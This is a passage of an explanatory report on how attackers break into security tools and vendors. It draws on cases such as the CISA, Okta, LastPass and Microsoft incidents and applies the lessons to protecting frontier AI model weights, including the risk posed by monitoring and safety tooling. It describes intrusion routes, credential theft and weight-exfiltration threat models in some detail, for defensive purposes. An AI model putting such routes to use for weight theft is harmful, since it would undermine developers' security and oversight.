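# Attacks on Security Infrastructure and the Protection of Frontier AI Model Weights

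## Security infrastructure, hygiene failures and model weights

Security infrastructure consists of the products, services and teams that protect other computer systems. It includes identity providers (services that check who is logging in), password managers, scanners that search code for weaknesses, firewalls and monitoring software, along with the staff who run them. Attackers regularly break into both these tools and the companies that sell them, known as security vendors, often by ordinary means. Why this happens matters to AI companies because they rely on the same kinds of tools to prevent theft of their strongest models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does.

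A case from May 2026 shows how ordinary a security failure can be. A contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that advises others on protecting their computers, kept working administrator keys to the agency's cloud accounts in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. The contractor had switched off a default setting that blocks people from publishing secrets. CISA later found no use of the keys outside its own environments, according to the post-mortem in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident*.

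### Product flaws, vendor breaches and defenders' lapses

News reports use much the same words for quite different events. A flaw in a security product is a defect in the software or device itself. Every customer who runs the affected version has it, and the vendor has to fix it. If attackers exploit the flaw before a fix exists, it is called a zero-day. Edge devices are firewalls, remote-access gateways and other equipment that stands between an internal network and the internet. Flaws in them are a particular problem because anyone online can try to exploit them.

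A vendor breach is an intrusion into the vendor's own network. Its product may be sound, and the harm to customers depends on what the vendor stored for them or could change on their machines. In other cases, such as CISA's leak, the product works and the vendor has not been breached, but an organisation's own defenders have left something unsecured.

Confusing these events wastes time. The researcher who found the CISA keys emailed the contractor, then tried the agency's vulnerability-reporting platform, and finally went to a reporter. The platform is meant for software flaws that affect the wider community. CISA conceded in its post-mortem that its reporting channels were not well defined.

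One security failure can also lead to another. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, started with a flaw in another company's media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years, as the research organisation RAND (2024) notes in its study of how to secure model weights.

### Credentials, pipelines and reach

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). Programs need credentials too, because they fetch data and start servers without a person present. Many of these credentials carry standing access, which is permission that stays active all the time instead of being granted for one task and then expiring. Standing access is convenient, but it lets a thief use a stolen credential at any time until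 someone cancels it.

Credential rotation means replacing credentials and cancelling the old ones, either routinely or after a breach. Cancelling the old ones provides the protection, because a thief can keep using a stolen credential for as long as it works.

When a programmer submits a change, a build pipeline, often called CI/CD, automatically collects the code it needs, runs the tests, assembles the finished program and sends it to the machines that will run it. To do this unattended, the pipeline must hold credentials for many of the systems involved, so an attacker who controls it can read, change or run a great deal. The CISA leak included a password to the agency's store of software packages, and the security consultant Philippe Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that tampering there would have spread with every new build. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account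 only the permissions it needs, but this is hard to do for a pipeline. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs points out in ITPro's *Software supply chain attacks are rife* that a pipeline uses numerous systems, and someone has to manage the permissions for all of them.

Reach also explains the supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker gets to victims through software or a service they already trust. Security Magazine's *CISA and NIST release new interagency resource* (2021) describes the classic form, in which an attacker enters a software vendor's network and adds malicious code to the product before it ships. Attackers used this method against SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The abuse of Kaspersky antivirus software to steal files from the US National Security Agency, which SecurityWeek includes in a list of notorious cases, fits this description less neatly.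 Antivirus software has permission to read a machine's files from the day it is installed, so an attacker who can direct it may not need a malicious update. The US standards agency NIST defines *cybersecurity risks throughout the supply chain* more broadly, to cover harm from suppliers, their products and their services.

### What counts as a hygiene failure

"Hygiene" is the trade's word for dull precautions that work only if people keep taking them. *Global Pandemics Influence on Cyber Security and Cyber Crimes* (2023) defines cyber hygiene as a set of consistent practices, among them regular backups, good passwords, second-factor login and prompt software updates. A hygiene failure, then, is a lapse in a well-known routine precaution that needed no new technique to prevent. Its common forms are these:

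- A credential outlives its purpose. The security firm GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub apps (add-on programs that act on code repositories) that still worked, some of them with administrator rights, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*.
- Rotation is incomplete. After a leak the organisation cancels some credentials and misses others, or takes too long. A week after the first warning, CISA was still struggling to cancel the leaked credentials, according to KrebsOnSecurity.
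- Work secrets sit on personal devices or accounts, out of the employer's sight. The CISA contractor's repository was a personal one, outside the agency's official GitHub account.
- Second-factor login is missing, so a stolen password is enough to take over the account. RAND lists a second factor among the precautions for SL1, the bottom rung of its five-step scale of protection, which is meant to stop amateurs.
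- A control exists but not everywhere. CISA was still consolidating its development environments under consistent controls when the leak came to light.
- A known flaw stays unpatched. In 2025 CISA (2025) published lessons from a breach at a federal agency where attackers had exploited a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing map data. The flaw had been public for weeks and stood in CISA's own catalogue of flaws under active attack, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*.

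Such lapses are very common. Arghire (2026) reports in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* that more than 500,000 working credentials were exposed in public GitHub repositories in the autumn of 2026. About 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub began blocking the publication of secrets by default. The block presumably stopped many others, but the count covers only those that got through.

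Security measures that require no new technique can still be expensive or difficult. CISA attributed its slow rotation to the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners, which is a believable reason. Lapses can also happen despite training. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, wrote in a comment under the original report that the contractor's repository also held certificates from a dozen security courses.

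Hindsight makes it hard to define a hygiene failure. Almost every breach includes some step that a familiar precaution would have stopped. If that were enough, almost every breach would count as a hygiene failure, and the statement that most breaches begin with one would be true by definition. A fairer test is whether a competent reviewer, using the guidance available the day before the breach, would have marked the precaution as missing.

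CISA's response plans are hard to classify. The agency had playbooks (step-by-step plans for handling an incident), but none for GitHub or cloud services, and its staff had to write one early in the response. The gap looks glaring after the leak, but a reviewer who asked for an incident plan the day before would have received one and might well have moved on. On the other hand, leaks through GitHub were not new by 2026, and a national cybersecurity agency should perhaps have planned for one. The missing playbook is probably better described as a planning gap than a hygiene failure, though a reasonable person could disagree. Disabling secret-blocking was clearly a hygiene failure. Anyone who compiles statistics on hygiene failures has to settle many cases like the playbook, and those decisions will affect the totals.

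Unpatched flaws raise the same difficulty, because there is always some delay between a fix's release and its installation. SL2, RAND's second-lowest security level, requires personal devices to install security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. The two-year delay in the LastPass case far exceeds both limits. The GeoServer flaw had been public for "weeks", which is much closer to them.

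### Model weights and where the copies are

A current AI model is a very large network of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model works through examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The weights are stored in files, which RAND estimated in 2024 had reached terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) for the most capable models. Anyone who has the files, suitable chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit) can run the model. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

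Someone who stole a model's weights would get the product of the whole investment without doing the research, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief could also remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights or in closely connected parts of the model. No one can recall the weights once copies circulate.

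Weights are in one respect easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because nobody can memorise terabytes of data, whereas an engineer can remember an architecture. RAND, in a later report on research insights, judges such insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread widely through an organisation. The size of the weight files also makes it possible to set an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time.

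Model weights are hard to protect because they are only valuable in use, and using them means making more copies. RAND considers five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Some of these are much more exposed than others. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that training tends to take place on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, whereas serving a model to customers spreads it over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. The served weights also stay the same through millions of requests, which gives an attacker time to steal them.

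Even at SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have copied the weights to a separate server without anyone keeping track. It asks the company either to prevent copies that break its rules or to search for them regularly. A forgotten copy is much like a key that still works after it is no longer needed. Anyone who steals that copy can run the model, however well the main copy is protected.

Customers and most employees need only the model's answers, not direct access to its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, lists four kinds of work that require direct access: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). It places all four in isolated enclaves and keeps experiments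 conducted by AI models outside them. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that people work through restricted interfaces that make copying difficult, which would partly ease this disagreement.

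A count of the people with access to a model leaves out the software that has access too. AI companies use safety tooling to test, monitor or restrict their models, including evaluation software, classifiers that flag harmful requests or answers, and activity logs. Some of these tools need close access to the model, and their access deserves the same scrutiny as an employee's.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

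Security tools attract attackers because of their reach. In theory, attackers would prefer these tools if they gain more from compromising one than from compromising an ordinary program. Incident reports show how intruders used that reach but seldom why they chose the target, and they may overrepresent security companies, whose breaches are more newsworthy. Establishing that security products attract attackers would require statistics comparing them with other software in equally wide use. Deliberate tests of security products show only whether they have flaws to find.

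Known intrusions usually begin in mundane ways, but whether most intrusions do is uncertain. Post-mortems are the best evidence of how a particular intrusion began, but they can't establish proportions when the total is unknown. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that even the number of data breaches last year is unknown. The published cases are also a skewed sample. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, so the public record probably makes break-ins look more mundane than they are. Breached companies have a motive to call their attackers sophisticated, which skews the record the other way. Counts of exposed credentials don't show how many were used in break-ins. CISA's keys were public for almost six months, as KrebsOnSecurity reported in July, but the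 agency's logs showed no outside use of them.

Both of these claims hold for AI companies guarding weights, where direct evidence is scarcest. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about the AI developers Meta and Mistral. The two findings are compatible, since a leak can begin with someone who received the weights legitimately. The remaining evidence comes from other kinds of breaches at AI companies, the companies' own disclosures, court records and expert threat models, which are structured judgements about who might steal the weights and how.

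Court records mostly cover insiders, meaning people with authorised access who misuse it, who act under pressure or deception, or who obtained it under a false identity. These records are strong evidence about the individuals concerned but contain nothing about anyone who escaped notice. Threat models can cover attacks that nobody has yet seen, but they rely on opinion. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weak attackers can do and much less about the strongest states, whose operations are the hardest to keep out.

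## Theory: why attackers would choose the defender's own tools

The main reason to expect attacks on security tools is that an attacker should gain much more by taking one over than by taking over an ordinary program. A security tool needs wide permissions to do its job, and few other controls monitor it. One vendor supplies it to many customers, who trust its traffic and its updates. Most of this reasoning predates today's security industry and comes from papers about shared mainframes, compilers, Windows and nuclear guards, and each step in it is open to objection.

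### Wide permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed eight principles for designing computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Another, economy of mechanism, means keeping the protection mechanisms small and simple. A mistake that opens an unwanted way in goes unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users don't try improper routes. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which works only if there is little code.

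Security tools are hard to reconcile with both principles. An antivirus program has access to every file on a machine and also needs code to interpret many file formats. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, so the component that does the checking has to handle every request. An identity provider does roughly this for a whole company.

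Many tools, however, have more permission than their job requires. A program that looks for flaws in code has to read the code, but it doesn't need to change it or hold the credentials for publishing it. One remedy is to remove the permissions a tool doesn't need. Saltzer and Schroeder offered another, separation of privilege, in which an action needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single breach of trust is enough. Both remedies work well against sabotage but less well against theft, because any program that can read a file can copy it. A tool that must read model weights therefore remains dangerous even if it can't alter anything.

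### Many customers behind one vendor

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly had turned the world's computers into a monoculture. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because each new machine nearly always had the same flaws as the last. Spare machines don't help against such an attack if they share the flaw. The paper recommended diversity, including a rule that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

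The report was about operating systems, but its reasoning also applies to a popular firewall. It applies even more directly to a vendor's update service, through which an attacker could reach every customer without needing a worm to spread between them.

Dave Aucsmith, who replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), objected that diversity costs money and adds complexity. An airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them. Aucsmith named antivirus software and firewalls as the part of computing that was already diverse. Microsoft later tried a cheaper form of diversity, scrambling the code in Windows Vista to make it more resilient to worms, but Geer still thought the risk was unchanged, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Such scrambling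 would not stop a malicious update, because every copy of the product would still accept it.

Geer and colleagues worried that a single attack could hit everyone, and diversity prevents that. But it has a drawback for a company with one secret to protect. If two rival products can both read the weights, a thief needs to compromise only one of them and can choose which.

Geer and colleagues also argued that unique, valuable targets are easy to identify, so defenders can concentrate their people and money around them. This counts against the payoff argument. A large security vendor is such a target, and it can afford better protection than most of its customers, though whether it pays for that protection depends on its incentives.

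### Trusted updates

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a trusted tool can be compromised in a way that reviewing its source code would not reveal. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form that machines run. Whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added another that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He then deleted both from the source. Reviewers would now find nothing wrong with the source, but any compiler built from it using the altered compiler would still contain both changes.

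He concluded that no amount of source review protects people from untrusted code, and that he could have used any program that handles other programs. Build pipelines and code scanners are such programs, including Trivy, a scanner that attackers compromised in 2026. Customers of a commercial product often can't read its source. They also install updates quickly, as they should to fix old flaws, but this means a bad update reaches them sooner.

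Reproducible builds are a partial remedy. Several parties build the same source independently and compare the results, so a mismatch reveals tampering during the build. Wheeler (2023), in the mailing-list exchange *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, noted that this works only if nobody has subverted the tools themselves. For that case he recommends diverse double-compiling, in which a second compiler rebuilds the first from source and the results are compared. His correspondent replied that this method needs either a compiler one already trusts or two that don't share the same compromise. Both remedies therefore reduce the amount of software that people must trust, but they don't eliminate it. Neither helps if the malicious change is in the vendor's official source, or if the attacker logs in to the tool with a stolen password.

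### Thin oversight

A protection mechanism often has to protect itself. In the systems that Saltzer and Schroeder described, a supervisor program kept users apart, and it used the same hardware to keep those users away from itself. This avoids the need for separate hardware, but if the supervisor fails, there may be nothing else to catch the error. A company's monitoring software is in a similar position. It reads thousands of files and contacts its vendor's servers every day, so an attacker who does the same may look normal.

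Human guards present the same problem. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Without knowing what share of the staff were guards, we can't tell whether they steal more often than their colleagues, but a security plan that assumes guards are trustworthy ignores a large part of the insider threat.

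This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because oversight varies so much between companies. A company can keep its logs where the monitoring team can't edit them, or require two people for any sensitive change. Outside researchers also examine popular security products closely.

### What the attacker gains

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives a simple model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender puts in effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit and receives *v* if the system holds. The attacker puts in effort *y* at a cost of *d* per unit and receives *w* if it fails. The probability *P* that the system holds depends on the difference between the two efforts. Each side then chooses its effort to make its own expected payoff as large as possible:

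- Defender: *vP(x − y) − cx*
- Attacker: *w[1 − P(x − y)] − dy*

The outcome depends on two ratios of cost to benefit, *c/v* and *d/w*. If *c/v* is smaller, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If *c/v* is larger, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker still keeps attacking.

Varian did not apply this comparison to security vendors, but it extends to them easily. If a vendor's tool gives an attacker access to *n* customers, each worth the same to him, his prize *w* is *n* times as large and *d/w* falls to one *n*th of its previous value. The vendor's own stake *v* doesn't grow in proportion unless the vendor bears its customers' losses. With enough customers, the comparison favors the attacker.

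The extension assumes that *d* stays the same, which is doubtful. A vendor full of security specialists may be much harder to break into than an ordinary firm. An attacker who uses his access against hundreds of customers also runs a greater risk that one of them will notice and end his access to all of them. His average gain per attempt may therefore be modest even if a successful attack gains him a lot.

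The payoff also depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal gang that can make money from almost any company can benefit from access to all of a vendor's customers. Someone who wants the weights of one particular model gains nothing from the other customers, and may find it easier to get in through a careless contractor. The payoff argument is therefore weaker for weight theft than for crime in general, except where the tool has direct access to the weights.

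### Why competent firms still have lapses

None of this explains why firms that understand the danger leave passwords unchanged. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do.

Varian uses the walls of a city to distinguish three ways in which individual efforts combine. In a total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In a weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In a best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters. Protecting accounts is mostly a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable account, while the defender has to secure them all, including forgotten test accounts. If each of a thousand accounts independently had a 99.9% chance of being properly secured, the chance that all of them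 were would be only about 37%.

In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain from security, relative to the burden of providing it, sets the level for everyone. No one else has a reason to do more, because the extra effort would be wasted. When the burden differs from person to person, adding people makes the system less reliable, since the group is more likely to include someone who finds the precaution very burdensome. Varian also shows that if the burdens and benefits are the same for everyone, the weakest-link case produces the right amount of effort, however many people there are. The problem therefore comes from differences between people, which are common in a large company. For example, a contractor on a deadline may take a shortcut and leave before anyone exploits it.

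The harm from a security lapse also often falls on someone else. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Tyler Moore describe insecurity as an externality, a side effect that harms other people, like smoke from a coal fire. A computer owner might well spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying his own hard disk, but is less likely to spend it to stop his machine from attacking a wealthy corporation's website. Similarly, a security vendor may lose business and reputation when a breach exposes its customers' data, but a customer whose secrets are stolen can lose far more.

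Making the vendor pay for everything would not solve this because, as Varian shows, a customer who is fully compensated for a failure has no reason to take care. That does no harm if the vendor can do all the work, but in a weakest-link system the customer must take care too. The better rule is negligence, under which a party pays only if its effort fell below a set standard of due care. This standard is close to the competent-reviewer test for a hygiene failure, and courts would face the same hard cases.

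Exceptions for trusted staff are another source of lapses. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide warns of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that employees they like are also trustworthy. In a security company, managers could easily assume the same of experts. The engineers who know most about attacks are the obvious candidates for standing access and the hardest to refuse. Their motives may be excellent, but the design writer Don Norman points out in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the best and most motivated staff, including security professionals, also bypass rules.

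### When safeguards add risk

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces at length.

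One risk of redundancy is the common-mode error, a single fault that brings down every component. An extra engine on an aircraft makes it more likely that at least one keeps running, but also more likely that one catches fire and destroys the rest. Boeing weighed these effects and put two engines on the 777, although many other long-range aircraft had three or more. In a guard force, the equivalent of an engine fire is a guard who works for the attackers.

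Sagan's second reason is shirking. Guards, unlike engines, know about each other, and each may relax, expecting a colleague to act. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a backup seal, but the cold had weakened both seals. An AI company might make the same mistake by giving more people access to its weights because it has just bought another monitoring system.

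Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turned Sagan's reasons into a computer simulation. When the guard force grew but the capacity to supervise it did not, infiltrators became more likely, and security rose at first and then fell. Shirking led to wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent with one another but provides little evidence of how often these problems occur.

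Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that having more guards can also help against insiders. A small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor among five guards is a much bigger problem than one among twenty. This argument applies only partly to software. A second tool can check the first, but if each can read the weights alone, there is no two-person rule, and a thief needs to compromise only one of them.

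### A worked example

The aircraft-engine trade-off can be put into numbers for security tools. The figures here are invented, and the events are assumed to be independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of another.

A company faces a 10% chance each year that someone will steal its weights by ordinary means. It buys a monitoring tool that blocks 40% of this risk, leaving 6%. However, a thief also has a 2% chance each year of getting the weights through the tool itself. The weights stay safe only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.921. The total risk of theft has fallen from 10% to 7.9%, so the tool was worth having.

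The company then buys four more tools. Each one blocks a tenth of the remaining ordinary risk, which reduces it to 6% × 0.9⁴ = 3.9%. But each one also adds its own route to the weights, with a 2% chance of success. The chance that all five of those routes fail is 0.98⁵ = 0.9039, so the chance that the weights stay safe is 0.9606 × 0.9039 = 0.868. The total risk rises to 13.2%, which is higher than with no tools at all.

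Suppose the company keeps all five tools but cuts the chance of theft through each tool's own route to 0.2%. The chance that all five routes fail is 0.998⁵ = 0.990. The chance that the weights stay safe is then 0.9606 × 0.990 = 0.951, so the total risk is 4.9%.

| Number of tools | Ordinary risk left | Total risk, 2% route per tool | Total risk, 0.2% route per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
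| 1 | 6.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 4.9% |

The second tool removes only 0.6 percentage points of ordinary risk, so it is worth adding only if the risk of attackers getting in through the tool itself is below about 0.6%. By the fifth tool, that limit has fallen below 0.5%, because each new tool has less ordinary risk left to remove but adds the same risk of its own.

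A tool's access therefore matters more than the number of tools. There are two ways to get from 2% to 0.2%. The vendor can make the tool harder to break into, which the customer has little influence over, or the customer can limit the tool's access so that a thief who takes it over still doesn't have the weights. If the tool can see only activity logs, the thief gets only those logs, unless someone has left a credential in them.

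Real events are seldom independent, a point that *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) makes about backup components in general. By assuming independence, the table could overstate or understate the risk. If one administrator's account controls all five tools, their routes tend to open together, and the chance that at least one opens in a given year is lower than the table implies. But a thief with that account could switch off all five tools at once, and the ordinary risk would return to 10%.

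The fixed percentages are a more serious simplification, because attackers adapt. A thief who finds the ordinary routes blocked may turn to the tools, and then the 2% goes up. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares a model in which both attacker and defender make choices with an older one in which only the defender does. In the first model, the attacker's choices add substantially to the risk, and the defender's best level of spending is generally well above that in the older model.

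### The missing rates

Bunn used Sagan's own figures to show that changing the assumptions can reverse the advice. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force no longer became useless. With a reduction of 5%, it quickly became almost perfectly effective and stayed that way well beyond a dozen guards. Bunn concluded that first principles couldn't settle which assumption was right. He recommended collecting data from mock attacks, even though the guards in such exercises know they are being tested.

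Theory leaves the same gap for security tools. It gives good reasons to think that a tool with wide reach is worth attacking, and it explains why the people in charge of one might leave it poorly protected. But it can't be used to work out how many attacks are attempted each year, what share succeed, or what share of the successful ones end in theft. Whether a tool was worth buying depends on whether the chance of theft through the tool itself is nearer to 2% or 0.2%, and only records of actual breaches and tests of actual products can help narrow that down.

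## Incident reports from breached security companies and agencies

Case reports show how particular lapses led to breaches, how far the intruders got and what stopped them, but they can't supply the missing rates. Twelve cases from 2011 to 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Independent or official inquiries cover only DigiNotar, Microsoft and LastPass. For the others, the main source is usually the victim.

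### Keys that let a thief pass as someone else

Some security companies hold a secret that attackers value more than anything else the company owns. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that certifies the identity of websites, and browsers trusted any certificate it issued for any site. In the summer of 2011, an intruder got in through public web servers that ran outdated software and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach and reported in *Operation Black Tulip* (2011), its interim report, that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak password gave access to all of them. Fox-IT also found no antivirus software on the servers it examined.

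DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it could identify, but it missed the one for Google and did not disclose the breach. Users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, encountered that certificate, and whoever held it could have read their Gmail. The fraud came to light in late August because Google's Chrome browser checked the certificate against its own list of issuers allowed to certify Google's sites and warned a user in Iran. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

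Microsoft's case also involved a credential that should no longer have worked. In 2023 a group that the US government links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key signed the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the group could make a valid token for any user. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that examined major incidents, Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in March 2021. Microsoft had stopped rotating such keys by hand after doing so caused a large outage, and it had no alert for old keys. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open government mailboxes too.

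The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, but neither it nor Microsoft could establish how the group got the key. The State Department first noticed the theft because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Microsoft revoked the key and later gave more customers the same kind of logs for free.

RSA's break-in is harder to blame on anyone. The company made SecurID, small devices that display constantly changing login codes. In 2011 attackers emailed a spreadsheet to small groups of RSA employees, and one of them opened it. The file exploited a flaw in Adobe's Flash software that had no fix at the time, as RSA's Uri Rivner explained in *Anatomy of an Attack* (2011). The attackers moved from that employee's machine to accounts with more access and took information about SecurID. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used this information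 in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attack. RSA offered to replace customers' devices, and its parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on the response in one quarter.

Someone in a large company will always open an unexpected attachment, even though they shouldn't, and no update would have helped here. A reviewer might have asked why an ordinary employee's computer could lead to the secrets behind SecurID, but that is a criticism of RSA's network design rather than evidence that it neglected a routine precaution.

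Bit9 sold software that allows only approved programs to run. In 2012 attackers broke into one of its internet-facing web servers and later reached a machine that held a code-signing certificate. They used the certificate to make malicious programs appear to come from Bit9, then used those programs against three of its customers. Patrick Morley, the chief executive, admitted in *Bit9 and Our Customers' Security* (2013) that the company had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers. Bit9 revoked the certificate, installed the product on those computers and sent customers a patch to block the signed files. It stressed that the product had not failed, but its account doesn't show whether the product would have stopped the intruders.

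The attackers who breached RSA and Bit9 seem to have been targeting the companies' customers more than the companies themselves, as the payoff argument predicts. RSA's attackers, though, were apparently after a few defence firms, not the whole customer list.

### Work secrets in personal places

In the autumn of 2023, an intruder spent almost three weeks in the support system of Okta, an identity provider. The intruder got in through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. David Bradbury, Okta's head of security, said in November 2023 that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and that the service account's username and password had been saved in that profile. He thought the intruder had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or personal device, but he couldn't confirm it.

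Okta's support system held files from 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser sessions that customers had sent to help diagnose problems, and a few of these contained session tokens that still worked. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so someone who steals one needs neither the password nor the second factor. The intruder took over sessions at five customers, including the password manager 1Password, the access-control company BeyondTrust, and Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites.

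On 29 September 2023, an intruder used the session from one of 1Password's recordings to enter the company's Okta administration page, and 1Password noticed the same day, according to ThreatDown. 1Password concluded that the intruder had reached no user data, Digital Trends reports. BeyondTrust detected an intruder on 2 October and reported it to Okta, but had to keep pressing until Okta confirmed a breach on 19 October, according to ThreatDown. Okta disabled the service account, blocked personal Google profiles on work laptops and let customers tie an administrator's session to one network.

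The LastPass breach had two stages, each through a different employee's computer. In August 2022, an intruder used an employee's work laptop to steal source code and encrypted credentials from LastPass's development systems. The credentials could open the company's cloud backups, but only four senior engineers had access to the keys needed to decrypt the credentials. The intruder then exploited outdated media software on one of these engineers' home computers, recorded the engineer's master password as it was typed, and opened the engineer's work vault. The UK's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass £1.2 million in 2025, noted that the engineer had linked personal and work vaults under the same master password.

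LastPass evidently had not replaced the stolen backup credentials in time, apparently because it believed the decryption keys were safe. As a result, a thief stole the vaults of more than 25 million users, and some of the contents were unencrypted, KrebsOnSecurity reported. A series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts followed, and some experts concluded that thieves were cracking the vaults. US federal investigators took a similar view in a 2025 court filing about a theft of some $150 million. LastPass replaced its credentials and required longer master passwords, but these changes did not protect the vault copies already stolen.

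In the CISA case, the consultant Philippe Caturegli speculated that the contractor used a public GitHub repository to move files between a work laptop and a home computer. He told KrebsOnSecurity that many of the exposed passwords would also have been easy to guess. CISA said the contractor's purpose was to build cloud infrastructure, according to HSToday. The contractor made the secrets public, but CISA conceded that secrets had already accumulated in its own private repositories, where none should have been.

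CISA has since limited uploads to public repositories, using the security software already on its staff's machines. This should work on machines the agency manages, and the files had to leave a CISA system at some point, so the same control might have prevented the incident. It would not help once the files were on a home computer. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Adam Boileau, co-host of the podcast *Risky Business*, thought no technical control could stop an employee from opening a personal GitHub account. He is right about home computers but probably too pessimistic about machines the agency manages.

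In a letter to CISA, Representatives Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez suggested that the leak reflected a decline in the agency's security culture or an inability to manage its contractors. Senator Maggie Hassan pointed out that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. The staff cuts may well have contributed, since supervising contractors takes staff. But the published record doesn't show that a fully staffed CISA would have spotted a personal repository, and similar leaks also happen at companies that are adding staff.

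### Credentials that survive the clean-up

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024) describes how an intruder used credentials stolen in the Okta break-in to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source-code store in November 2023. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after the Okta break-in, but it missed one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed that they were not in use. The intruder gathered 76 code repositories, and Cloudflare assumed that all of them were stolen.

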